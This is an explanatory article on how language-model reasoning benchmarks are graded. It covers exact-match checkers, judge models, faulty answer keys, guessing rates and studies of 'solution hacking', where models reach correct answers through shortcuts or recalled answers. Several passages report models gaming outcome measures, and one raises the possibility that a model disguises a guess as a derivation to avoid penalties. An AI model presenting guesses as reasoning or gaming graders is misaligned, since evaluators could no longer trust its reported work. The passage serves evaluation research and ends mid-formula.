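# Exact-match scoring and step-level grading of reasoning in language model benchmarks

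## What is being graded: final answers, written solutions and reasoning traces

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems that measures how well a language model reasons. Most of these benchmarks store one short answer per problem, and a program marks a response right if its final answer equals the stored one. This is called exact-match scoring. Suppose the problem is "Compute 16/64 + 1/2." A solver cancels the two sixes to get 1/4, rewrites 1/2 as 2/4, adds, and answers 3/4. The answer is right, but the first step is invalid because striking out a digit that the numerator and denominator share is not division. The same move turns 12/24 into 1/4, when it actually equals 1/2.

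Exact-match scoring gives this response full marks because it checks only the final answer, the short result at the end of the response. A teacher would take marks off after reading the written solution, which is the argument the model presents as its reply. Many recent models also generate a long working text, called the reasoning trace, before they begin the reply.

The reasoning in a model's trace can differ from the reasoning in its written solution. When simplifying 16/64, a model might cancel the sixes in its trace, which is invalid, and then correctly write in its reply that dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. Or the trace might contain the cancellation, then a remark that it is invalid, then a fresh start. A grader who fails every text containing an invalid step would then penalize the model for a mistake it had already corrected.

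Older papers do not separate written solutions from reasoning traces, because the models of 2021 and 2022 usually produced a single text that was both. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, still divide a reasoning task into a query, a trace and an answer, and they count the visible solution as part of the trace. Their warning that a correct answer does not imply a correct trace therefore applies to both.

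### Who can see each object

Anyone who receives a response can read its final answer and, if the benchmark asked for one, its written solution, but the raw trace is often visible only to the developer. OpenAI says it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens (the word fragments that a model generates as it works) of its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Programmers can request a summary, and they pay for the hidden tokens either way. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, states that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit it unless the programmer requests it. Google also returns only summaries of what its Gemini models generate while thinking. By contrast, *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the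 answer.

Access to reasoning traces has narrowed over time, at least at Anthropic. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. In 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning text of its first reasoning models, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other developers to train their models on its reasoning work.

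With most closed models, an outside researcher can grade only the written solution or a summary of the trace, and a summary is a poor substitute for the steps. For example, "Simplified 16/64 to 1/4, then added 1/2" accurately summarizes the faulty working above but omits how the fraction was simplified, which a grader would want to know.

### What a score is evidence for

A benchmark score describes a set of responses. People usually want it to support a claim about an ability, which takes a further argument. *Construct validity* is the term from psychological testing for whether that argument holds. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines it as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. *Line Goes Up?* (2025)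 argues that a high score means little unless there is reason to believe that it estimates performance on related tasks outside the benchmark.

The fraction example supports this objection but also shows its limits. One correct 3/4 is no evidence that the solver can simplify 12/24. But apart from trivial cases such as shared trailing zeros, digit cancellation works for only four fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On a test of a few dozen assorted fractions, wrong answers would show that the solver's method is faulty without anyone reading its steps. So final answers provide information about method when there are many of them and the problems vary. How much they provide depends on how often bad reasoning produces the right answer, which varies by type of problem.

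Much of the dispute over grading is about which claim the score has to support. Final answers are direct evidence that a model gets answers right, and reading the steps adds little to that. Showing that a model can justify its answers requires a person or a program to read its written solutions. It is harder to show that a model's internal reasoning is sound. The reasoning trace is the closest thing to evidence for this, and only if the text reflects the computation that produced the answer, which researchers dispute.

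A score can also support a claim indirectly, through its relation to other scores. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that researchers embed each benchmark in a theory of how the ability it tests relates to other abilities, and use results across that network to constrain their claims. A theory of fraction arithmetic would presumably predict that a solver who adds fractions correctly can also spot an invalid cancellation. If a model added fractions well but was bad at spotting invalid cancellations, that would be evidence against treating its addition score as a measure of reasoning about fractions.

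### Outcomes and process

Grading final answers became standard through two datasets published in 2021. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a full worked solution. The scoring does not use these solutions; a program compares the model's final boxed answer with the stored one, allowing for equivalent ways of writing it. Hendrycks and colleagues considered it an advantage that this required no "cumbersome theorem proving environment".

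They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. Exact-match scoring gives those two responses the same score as blank pages, so it can reject mostly sound reasoning as well as accept faulty reasoning.

The other dataset was GSM8K, 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) checked only the final answer, so the written steps did not count toward the score. Writing out the steps still helped models reach the right answer. A smaller model's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the team trained it to output answers without any working. Cobbe and colleagues also trained a second model, a verifier, to pick out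 correct solutions, and labeled its training examples by final answer alone. They noted that some of those solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and called these false positives.

The vocabulary for the alternative came from work on training and AI safety. In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the group behind the research assistant Elicit, placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers optimize a system against its final results, to process-based, where people supervise the reasoning steps directly. They favored process because some tasks, such as long-range forecasts, have no outcome to check within a useful time, and because a system that learns from an outcome measure may learn to game it. They pointed out that people already trust some things because of the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb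 Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then compared the two experimentally on GSM8K. They measured the usual final-answer error and also trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one incorrect step. One model was trained to imitate human-written solutions, and another was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their final-answer errors were close, at 22.3% and 23.5% respectively, but their trace errors were 11.4% and 19.8%.

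One of the flawed solutions answers a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model writes that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two and answers 12. As in the 16/64 example, the answer is correct but the reasoning is wrong.

Uesato and colleagues found that supervision by final answers did about as well as process feedback on final-answer accuracy, and it required only one to four tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a worked solution. They regarded final-answer error as a fairly complete measure when a user can quickly check the result. It is less adequate for a student who needs the explanation.

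*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved the comparison to the harder MATH problems. Human labelers marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the team released 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The team used them to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and compared it with an outcome reward model, which learns only whether whole solutions end in the right answer. When a solution ends in a wrong answer, the outcome label shows that there is a mistake somewhere, while step labels also show where the first one is. In the 16/64 example, the outcome label is "correct" despite the mistake, so the outcome reward model learns to give the cancellation a high score.

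The process reward model was better at picking out correct solutions, and with its help the system solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. That figure is a final-answer score, because the reward model ranked many candidate solutions to each problem and a program checked the answer of the top-ranked one. A step scorer can misjudge many individual steps and still do well on this test, as long as the solution it ranks highest reaches the correct answer. The best-known result in favor of looking at steps therefore concerns training a scorer, and it does not show how well such a scorer would grade a benchmark.

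### Counting a grader's mistakes

Besides exact matching, methods for grading reasoning include automatic metrics, process reward models, general language models prompted as judges, human experts, and programs that check formal proofs. Comparing them requires a way to count their mistakes. In the invented counts below, a grader and a trusted expert each judged the same 100 solutions.

| | Expert finds the solution sound | Expert finds a flaw | Total |
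|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Grader rejects | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 14 flawed solutions that the grader accepts are false positives, and the 4 sound ones it rejects are false negatives. If the grader is an exact-match program, the 16/64 solution is a false positive, and a false negative might be a valid solution ending in "0.75" that the program rejects because it fails to recognize that 0.75 equals 3/4.

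Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are sound, here 56/70 or 0.80. Recall is the share of sound solutions that the grader accepts, 56/60 or about 0.93. Some studies of graders treat finding an error as the positive result, which changes the numbers. Recall would then be the share of flawed solutions that the grader catches, which is 26/40 or 0.65 on the same table.

Raw agreement between grader and expert is 82%, but two graders who accept most solutions will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

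kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader accepts 70% of solutions and the expert accepts 60%. By chance, they would both accept 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% and both reject 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A grader who accepted all 100 solutions would have perfect recall, 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.

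If the grader in the table is an exact-match program, we can calculate two more quantities, which are easy to confuse. Trace error, as Uesato and colleagues define it, is the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, which is 14/70, or 20%. The answer-reasoning gap is the share of all responses with a correct final answer minus the share that also have sound reasoning, which is 70% minus 56%, or 14 percentage points.

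The second quantity, the share of problems with both a right answer and sound steps, is more useful for comparing models. Multiplying the figures from Uesato and colleagues gives about 69% for the model that imitated human solutions and about 61% for the model that learned from final answers. On final answers alone, the two models are about one point apart.

Precision and recall are calculated as if the expert is right, while kappa measures agreement between raters without treating either as correct. This is useful because human readers of reasoning often disagree. The 19.8% trace error is an average over two raters. It falls to 7.9% if both must find an error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough, so the raters agreed on about 76% of the solutions. But each passed roughly 80% of what they read, so chance alone would produce about 68% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.25. These solutions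 all had correct final answers, where mistakes are presumably hardest to spot. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge significant noise in their trace error figures but hold that the general trends are still visible.

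## How exact-match scoring works and where it errs

To score a final answer, a program has to find it in the response, rewrite it in a standard form and compare it with the stored answer. Any of these steps can fail, and the stored answer can also be wrong.

### From response to mark

Exact-match scoring begins with the prompt. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used a common instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The scoring program finds the box in the response, copies its contents and normalizes them, for example by deleting spaces and rewriting a LaTeX fraction as "3/4".

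The scorer then compares the model's answer with the stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, lists three kinds of test: string rules, numeric tolerances and symbolic comparison. A string test checks whether the characters are the same, a numeric test whether the values are close, and a symbolic test whether algebra software can show that the expressions are equal. Some pipelines also use a language model to judge whether the two answers are equivalent. If the stored answer is 3/4, the tests typically behave as follows.

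| Final answer | String | Numeric, within 0.001 | Symbolic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.75 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 6/8 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.7501 | fail | pass | fail | varies |
| three quarters | fail | fail | fail | usually pass |

"Three quarters" fails the numeric and symbolic tests because the software can read only mathematical notation. The 0.7501 row shows the opposite risk, that a tolerance lets a wrong answer through. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or larger. That may be harmless for a measurement, but in a number theory problem whose answer is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 is wrong.

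According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only how a program extracts answers can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for a maximum and the points where it occurs. In all eight attempts, a model put the correct maximum in one box and the correct points in a second. The checker read only the last box, so it gave the model 0 out of 8.

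In FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often as an integer or a symbolic expression (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). This avoids having to search through text for the answer.

Some responses contain no answer because the model ran out of tokens, and evaluations handle these differently. Epoch AI sets a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, forces the model to submit something once it reaches 660,000, and gives no points if it never submits. Yoshida and colleagues, who were studying reasoning mistakes, excluded cut-off responses. Counting them as wrong is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what a system delivers within a token limit, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem.

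### Correct answers marked wrong

Checkers built from hand-written rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86%, so the checkers rejected about one correct response in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset and was below 60% on general science questions. GPT-4o provided the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).

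Many of the rejected answers differ from the stored one only in notation. *TinyV* (2025) cites an interval that ends in "∞" where the stored answer has "+∞", and Yoshida and colleagues note that exact matching treats 1−√2 and −√2+1 as different. Recognizing other equivalent answers takes some knowledge of the question. Huang and colleagues mention 0.5π and 90° in geometry, and "3 hours" and "180 minutes". In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of a sample of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. Some of Gemini's judgments were presumably wrong, so this figure only approximates the checker's recall. The checker had the most trouble with lists and phrases, but it failed even on multiple-choice questions when a model wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter.

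Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower for stronger models, because these solve complex problems whose answers the rules handle badly. This can distort comparisons between models, whereas false negatives that affected all models equally would lower every score without changing the ranking. Suppose one model solves 70% of problems and another 80%, and the checker recognizes 95% of the first model's correct answers but only 86% of the second's. The models would score 66.5% and 68.8%, reducing the ten-point gap to 2.3 points.

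Exact-match scoring can give a model no credit for mostly sound work. Among 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was marked wrong on, Yoshida and colleagues found 37 in which the model reached the right conclusion but then wrote a different value as its answer. In another 15, the stored answer was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable, for instance because the two differed only in whether they included a unit.

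### Asking a model whether two answers match

A language model can recognize a correct answer written in words, such as "three quarters", so using one to compare answers is an obvious remedy for false negatives. This job is narrower than grading reasoning, because the model is given the stored answer and only has to check whether the response agrees with it, but it can still be hard. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem whose stored answer is the sum of min(n+1−i, 2i−1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, or n(n+1)/3 rounded up. Both expressions give 1, 2, 4 and 7 for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, but showing that they always agree requires a proof. Two mathematicians worked through it with the help of several language models.

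The choice of judge can change which model comes first. Ballon and colleagues used both Omni-Judge, which came with the original dataset, and GPT-5 mini to mark the same answers to 4,181 competition problems. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini did the marking. Mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where the dataset was not at fault, usually because it misjudged equivalence. In one case it did not recognize that two fractions were equal, an error that algebra software would have avoided.

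In a study of whether models can combine intermediate results, Wang and colleagues compared a strict answer-checking program with stronger judges. The program extracts the boxed answer, parses it according to its expected type (such as a number, a set or an interval), tests symbolic equality, and applies a second symbolic checker. It rejects the answer if any stage fails. When GPT-5.5 judged the same 997 responses as the program, it accepted 127 that the program rejected and rejected only one that the program accepted.

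To find out which was right, one of the researchers examined 40 of the 127 disagreements without seeing either verdict. Six of these responses ended before any answer could be judged. Of the other 34, 18 were correct answers that the program could not parse or match, 6 had defective stored answers, and 10 were mistakes by GPT-5.5. The two graders failed in different situations:

| Why the program rejected the response | Cases decided | Program or stored answer at fault | GPT-5.5 at fault |
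|---|---|---|---|
| It could not parse the answer | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| It found no boxed answer | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| It found the answers unequal | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In all eight of GPT-5.5's mistakes in the middle row, the response stopped partway through the reasoning without giving an answer, and GPT-5.5 gave it credit for the reasoning so far. Scaled up to all 127 disagreements, the results imply that the program wrongly rejected an answer, or relied on a defective stored one, in about 8.7% of all responses, and that GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted about 4.0%. These estimates are rough because they rest on 34 cases. Wang and colleagues kept the program because their experiment compared prompts that differ in how much unfinished work they produce, and a judge that rewards unfinished work would have favored the prompts that produce more of it.

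Models trained to compare answers do not remove the trade-off. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one model response that human experts labeled correct or incorrect. Given the full responses, four versions of xVerify, a trained answer checker, accepted at least 94% of the correct ones in chemistry but only 54% to 65% in mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model, accepted 92% of the correct mathematics responses when it had to give its verdict immediately, but only 48% when it could write at length first. Its overall accuracy in mathematics was 78% either way, close to xVerify's 79% to 83%. Checkers with similar accuracy can therefore shift a benchmark score in opposite directions, because rejecting correct answers lowers the score and accepting wrong ones raises it.

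One way to combine the methods is to run the rules first and show a model only the responses they reject. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. The table above suggests asking the model only about answers the program found but could not parse, and marking a response with no answer as wrong. That would have avoided most of GPT-5.5's mistakes in the sample while recovering most of the correct answers the program missed.

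### Wrong answer keys

A perfect matching program still gives the wrong mark if the stored answer is wrong. If a share w of the stored answers are wrong, a solver that gets every problem right scores only 1 − w. Some stored answers are corrupted. Wang and colleagues found one that read "15to25" and others that broke off in the middle. Others are mathematical mistakes, such as one that gave 4884 as the largest palindrome of a certain form instead of 49894, which is 101 × 494. One problem in a dataset that Ballon and colleagues examined is to find all pairs of positive integers (m, n) such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The stored answer lists four pairs but omits (9, 2), although 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was told to treat the stored answer as correct.

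Expert review does not reliably prevent such errors. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and other mathematicians reviewed them. When the benchmark appeared, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

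The benchmark changed between 2024 and 2026, so the 5% and 42% do not describe exactly the same problems. An error in a problem also does not always mean that its stored answer was wrong, since the question itself can be faulty. Even so, the second reviewers of 2024 evidently missed many errors. A problem that takes a specialist days to solve also takes a long time to check, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may miss the same gap the author missed.

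The same thing happened in physics a few months later, when Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations contributed by experts in *TheoPhysEval*. They initially marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the team widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

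At this level, when a strong model's answer differs from the key, there is as much reason to check the key as to mark the model down. But checking only the mismatches leaves in place any error that the model and the expert share. Two solvers are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident when the number is hard to guess, but they could both misread the question or copy the same mistaken formula from the literature.

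### How much guessing adds

Suppose a model solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, and each guess is right with probability g. Its expected score is

observed score = s + (1 − s)g

With four options and blind guessing, g is 1/4. A model that can solve 60% of the problems then scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%, and a model that can solve none still scores 25%. With an integer from 0 to 999, the format of the American competition AIME, g is 1/1000 and the 60% model scores 60.04%. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true solve rate:

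s = (observed score − g) / (1 − g)

The chance of guessing correctly, g, is hard to know because models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out two of four options has a g of 1/2, and one that can narrow an answer to small even numbers has a g much higher than 1 in 1,000.

Guessing matters more when a benchmark allows several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses has the correct final answer. If a model cannot solve a problem and makes k independent guesses, each with probability g of being correct, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − g)^k. With g = 2% and 64 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%.

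| Chance that one guess is right | Score if the model solves 60% | Pass@64 from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (four options) | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 60.8% | 73% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 47% |
| 0.1% (integer from 0 to 999) | 60.04% | 6% |

The last column is roughly an upper limit, because a model's guesses are not independent. If it makes the same wrong guess every time, 64 attempts are no better than one. But a rate of correct guesses that is negligible for a single attempt can account for much of a Pass@64 score.

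Benchmark designers can make g small by choosing questions that are hard to guess. Besiroglu and colleagues call the FrontierMath problems "guessproof" because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics is meant to be below 1%. Reviewers also check the problems for shortcuts. In 2024 no model solved more than 2% of the problems, so a 1% rate of correct guesses could still have supplied about half of a 2% score.

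Many of the answers in TheoPhysEval were originally formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways. The benchmark gives each quantity a numerical value and asks for the resulting number, which is easier to compare and harder to guess. It also includes values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list of inputs does not reveal which ones belong in the formula.

Requiring a large number as the answer protects against blind guesses but not against informed ones. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the first 1,234 odd numbers. A solver can work out that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, assume that the pattern n² continues, and answer 1,522,756 without proving that it does. A correct large answer shows that the solver found a procedure that gives the right result, but not that the solver knew why it works.

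### The case for matching answers, and its reach

Despite these errors, answer matching has advantages that no method of grading steps fully shares. First, once the key exists, a computer can mark another response in a moment, while a proof takes an expert to read. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, human judgment is still the most reliable way to grade written proofs but does not scale. A model can instead write a proof that a computer can check, which removes the need for a human grader, but some systems that do this cost over $50 per problem.

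Exact-match scoring costs little, so tests can include more questions, which makes comparisons between models more reliable. The proof competitions that MathArena added in 2025 and 2026 have 6 to 12 problems each. *Beyond Benchmarks* treats them as too small to rank models reliably and uses them only to follow the progress of the field. By contrast, MathArena drew 103 final-answer questions from research papers that appeared in the first four months of 2026, and it adds new ones every month.

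A rule-based program always gives the same answer the same score, and anyone can inspect the rules to see why it rejected an answer. Its mistakes are therefore easier to fix than those of a human or model judge. If someone finds a wrong reference answer or a missing rule, they can correct it and rescore the saved answers without rerunning the models.

Finally, exact-match scoring ignores style and method. An elegant solution, a clumsy one and a brute-force computation get the same mark if they reach the same answer. By contrast, some language model judges favor responses from their own model, and a human grader may be impatient with an unfamiliar approach. But exact-match scoring also misses invalid steps that lead to a correct answer, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

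Exact-match scoring depends on questions with a short, unique answer. Ballon and colleagues found 115 problems in their dataset that ask for a proof. One had the stored answer "Yes, proven", and a judge marked GPT-5 wrong even though it had stated that the claim was true and supplied a proof. Another 54 problems ask for an estimate and award points according to how close it is. On one of these, GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the competition's rules, but the judge marked it wrong because it did not match the exact value.

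The need for checkable answers also affects which subjects a benchmark covers. Chandra and colleagues note that hard calculations with checkable answers are easier to construct in quantum field theory than in some other areas of physics. They add that such a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something computable.

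## How often correct answers rest on guessing or faulty reasoning

Several groups have estimated how often language models reach correct answers by guessing or faulty reasoning, by having people or other models read the solutions. The estimates range from about 2% of solutions on easy problems to most of the correct answers on some olympiad problems. They vary because the studies used different models and problems, and because graders disagree about what counts as a flaw.

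### Routes to an unearned answer

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the flaws in solutions that reached correct answers, all from a small model that had learned from final answers alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) collects shortcuts that much larger models took in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The second example in the table is invented, and the others draw on these two papers.

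| Route | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Asked for a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass, a model remembers thallium sulfate and checks that it fits | Calculations that rule out the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%) |
| Partial enumeration | To find every positive integer n with 2^n = n², a solver tries 1 to 10 and answers 2 and 4 | A proof that no larger n works |
| Extrapolation | A model lists the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guesses a general formula based on the golden ratio | A proof that the pattern continues |
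| Guessed formula | Asked for the longest tour of 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle, a model states a "known" formula and tests it on 4, 6 and 8 points | A derivation of the formula |
| Errors that cancel | A solver finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | The correct value of x |
| Unsupported jump | After two failed attempts to find a pair of functions, a model writes down the correct pair | Any reason for choosing that pair |

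Mang and colleagues call the sudden jumps "miracle steps". These made up 21 of the 131 flaws they counted, and numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, made up 22. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was failing to check a precondition, such as dividing by x without showing that x is not zero. A study that labels each solution either sound or flawed treats these errors alike, although a teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked precondition and all the marks for cancelling the sixes.

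To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing out any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step, and for 63% of those on which it had made another kind of flaw. Mang and colleagues concluded that the model had probably memorized some of the answers.

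Educated guessing could also explain some of this. One problem asks how many integers up to 2024 have a certain property. The model's candidates include 1012 (about a half of 2024), 1518 (three quarters), 506 (a quarter), 675 (a third) and the correct answer, 809 (two fifths). A model that guessed simple fractions of 2024 would produce such a list without having seen the answer.

### Shortcuts on hard science problems

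The most detailed study of these shortcuts is the one by Ren and colleagues, from August 2026. They use the term *solution hacking* for a response that reaches the correct answer but replaces an essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a way of exercising the ability the problem targets. They apply three tests:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step? Guessing an incidental value does not count.
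- Does it bypass the ability that the problem targets? A valid method that differs from the reference solution does not count.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Whether a technique counts as a hack therefore depends on how it is used. Trying candidates is acceptable if the search covers every possibility, and a numerical check is acceptable if the model has already derived the result.

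A hacked solution may contain no false statements, so looking for incorrect steps is a poor way to find it. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correctly answered problems, it flagged 85% of the hacked solutions but also 53% of the clean ones, usually for minor errors.

**Expert labels.** Twenty-one experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each expert worked in their own field, without knowing which model had written a solution or what an automatic check had concluded. They judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacked (45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics). The sample deliberately included many solutions that the automatic check had flagged, so these percentages don't estimate how common hacking is. Only one expert labeled each solution, so the study couldn't measure how often experts would disagree.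 Readers in the study by Uesato and colleagues often disagreed.

The same three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each solution was hacked. No model judged its own work, so a solution by one of the three counted as hacked only if both of the others flagged it. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, with a kappa of about 0.45.

Ren and colleagues ran the detector on 603 solutions to easy textbook problems and 3,528 solutions to harder problems from competitions and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions in many subjects. The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to the exam questions.

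These percentages include responses with wrong answers, although the definition of solution hacking requires a correct answer. The two higher figures also combine results from eleven models, some of them weak. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%, so shortcuts still become more common as problems get harder.

How often the detector flags solutions depends on more than difficulty. It flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a physics benchmark among the hardest in the study, and 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that integers are easier to guess and check than formulas.

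The important figure for benchmark scores is the share of correct answers that the detector flagged. The table lists this share for seven of the eleven models, along with derivation-adjusted accuracy (the share of all responses that are both correct and unflagged) and, in the last column, the answer-reasoning gap.

| Model | Correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Gap in points |
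|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% | 10.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 28.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% | 4.4 |

After the adjustment, GPT-5.5 drops from first to third among the eleven models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth to second. But part of Gemini's advantage may come from the voting rule. Gemini was on the panel and didn't vote on its own solutions, so flagging one of them took both remaining votes, whereas flagging one of GPT-5.5's took two out of three.

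The answer check was also lenient. It accepted any number within 5% of the stored answer, so 560 would pass where the answer is 540. Some of the flagged "correct" answers may therefore have been wrong, and exact-match scoring would have rejected them.

Ren and colleagues also tested the three panel models on 1,008 problem attempts with prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let the models decline problems they could not solve rigorously. The mildest of the four prompts allowed enumeration where it was the intended method, if the model justified why its list of cases was complete. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline if any of those steps was a guess.

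| Prompt | Correct answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | All solutions flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Mildest | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

With the strictest prompt, reported accuracy fell by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues fairly conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts. But about two fifths of the loss was work that the detector had accepted as properly derived, so the prompt also discouraged sound solutions. The mildest prompt did not have this effect.

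On competition mathematics, one of the prompts raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models could evidently derive some of the answers they had previously given without a derivation. The prompt produced no such gain on the hardest problems.

The fall in flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9% may overstate the change in behavior. The prospect of a penalty for guessing could lead a model to make a guess look like a derivation, and the study found that automatic judges tend to miss recalled answers when the text after them reads like analysis.

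### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. On the expert-labeled set, the detector missed 40 of 103 hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean ones, so it undercounted hacked solutions. With the same error rates, it could overcount them on a set where a smaller share of solutions is hacked.

If a share p of solutions is hacked, a detector that catches 61% of hacked solutions and wrongly flags 17% of clean ones will flag

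flagged share = 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

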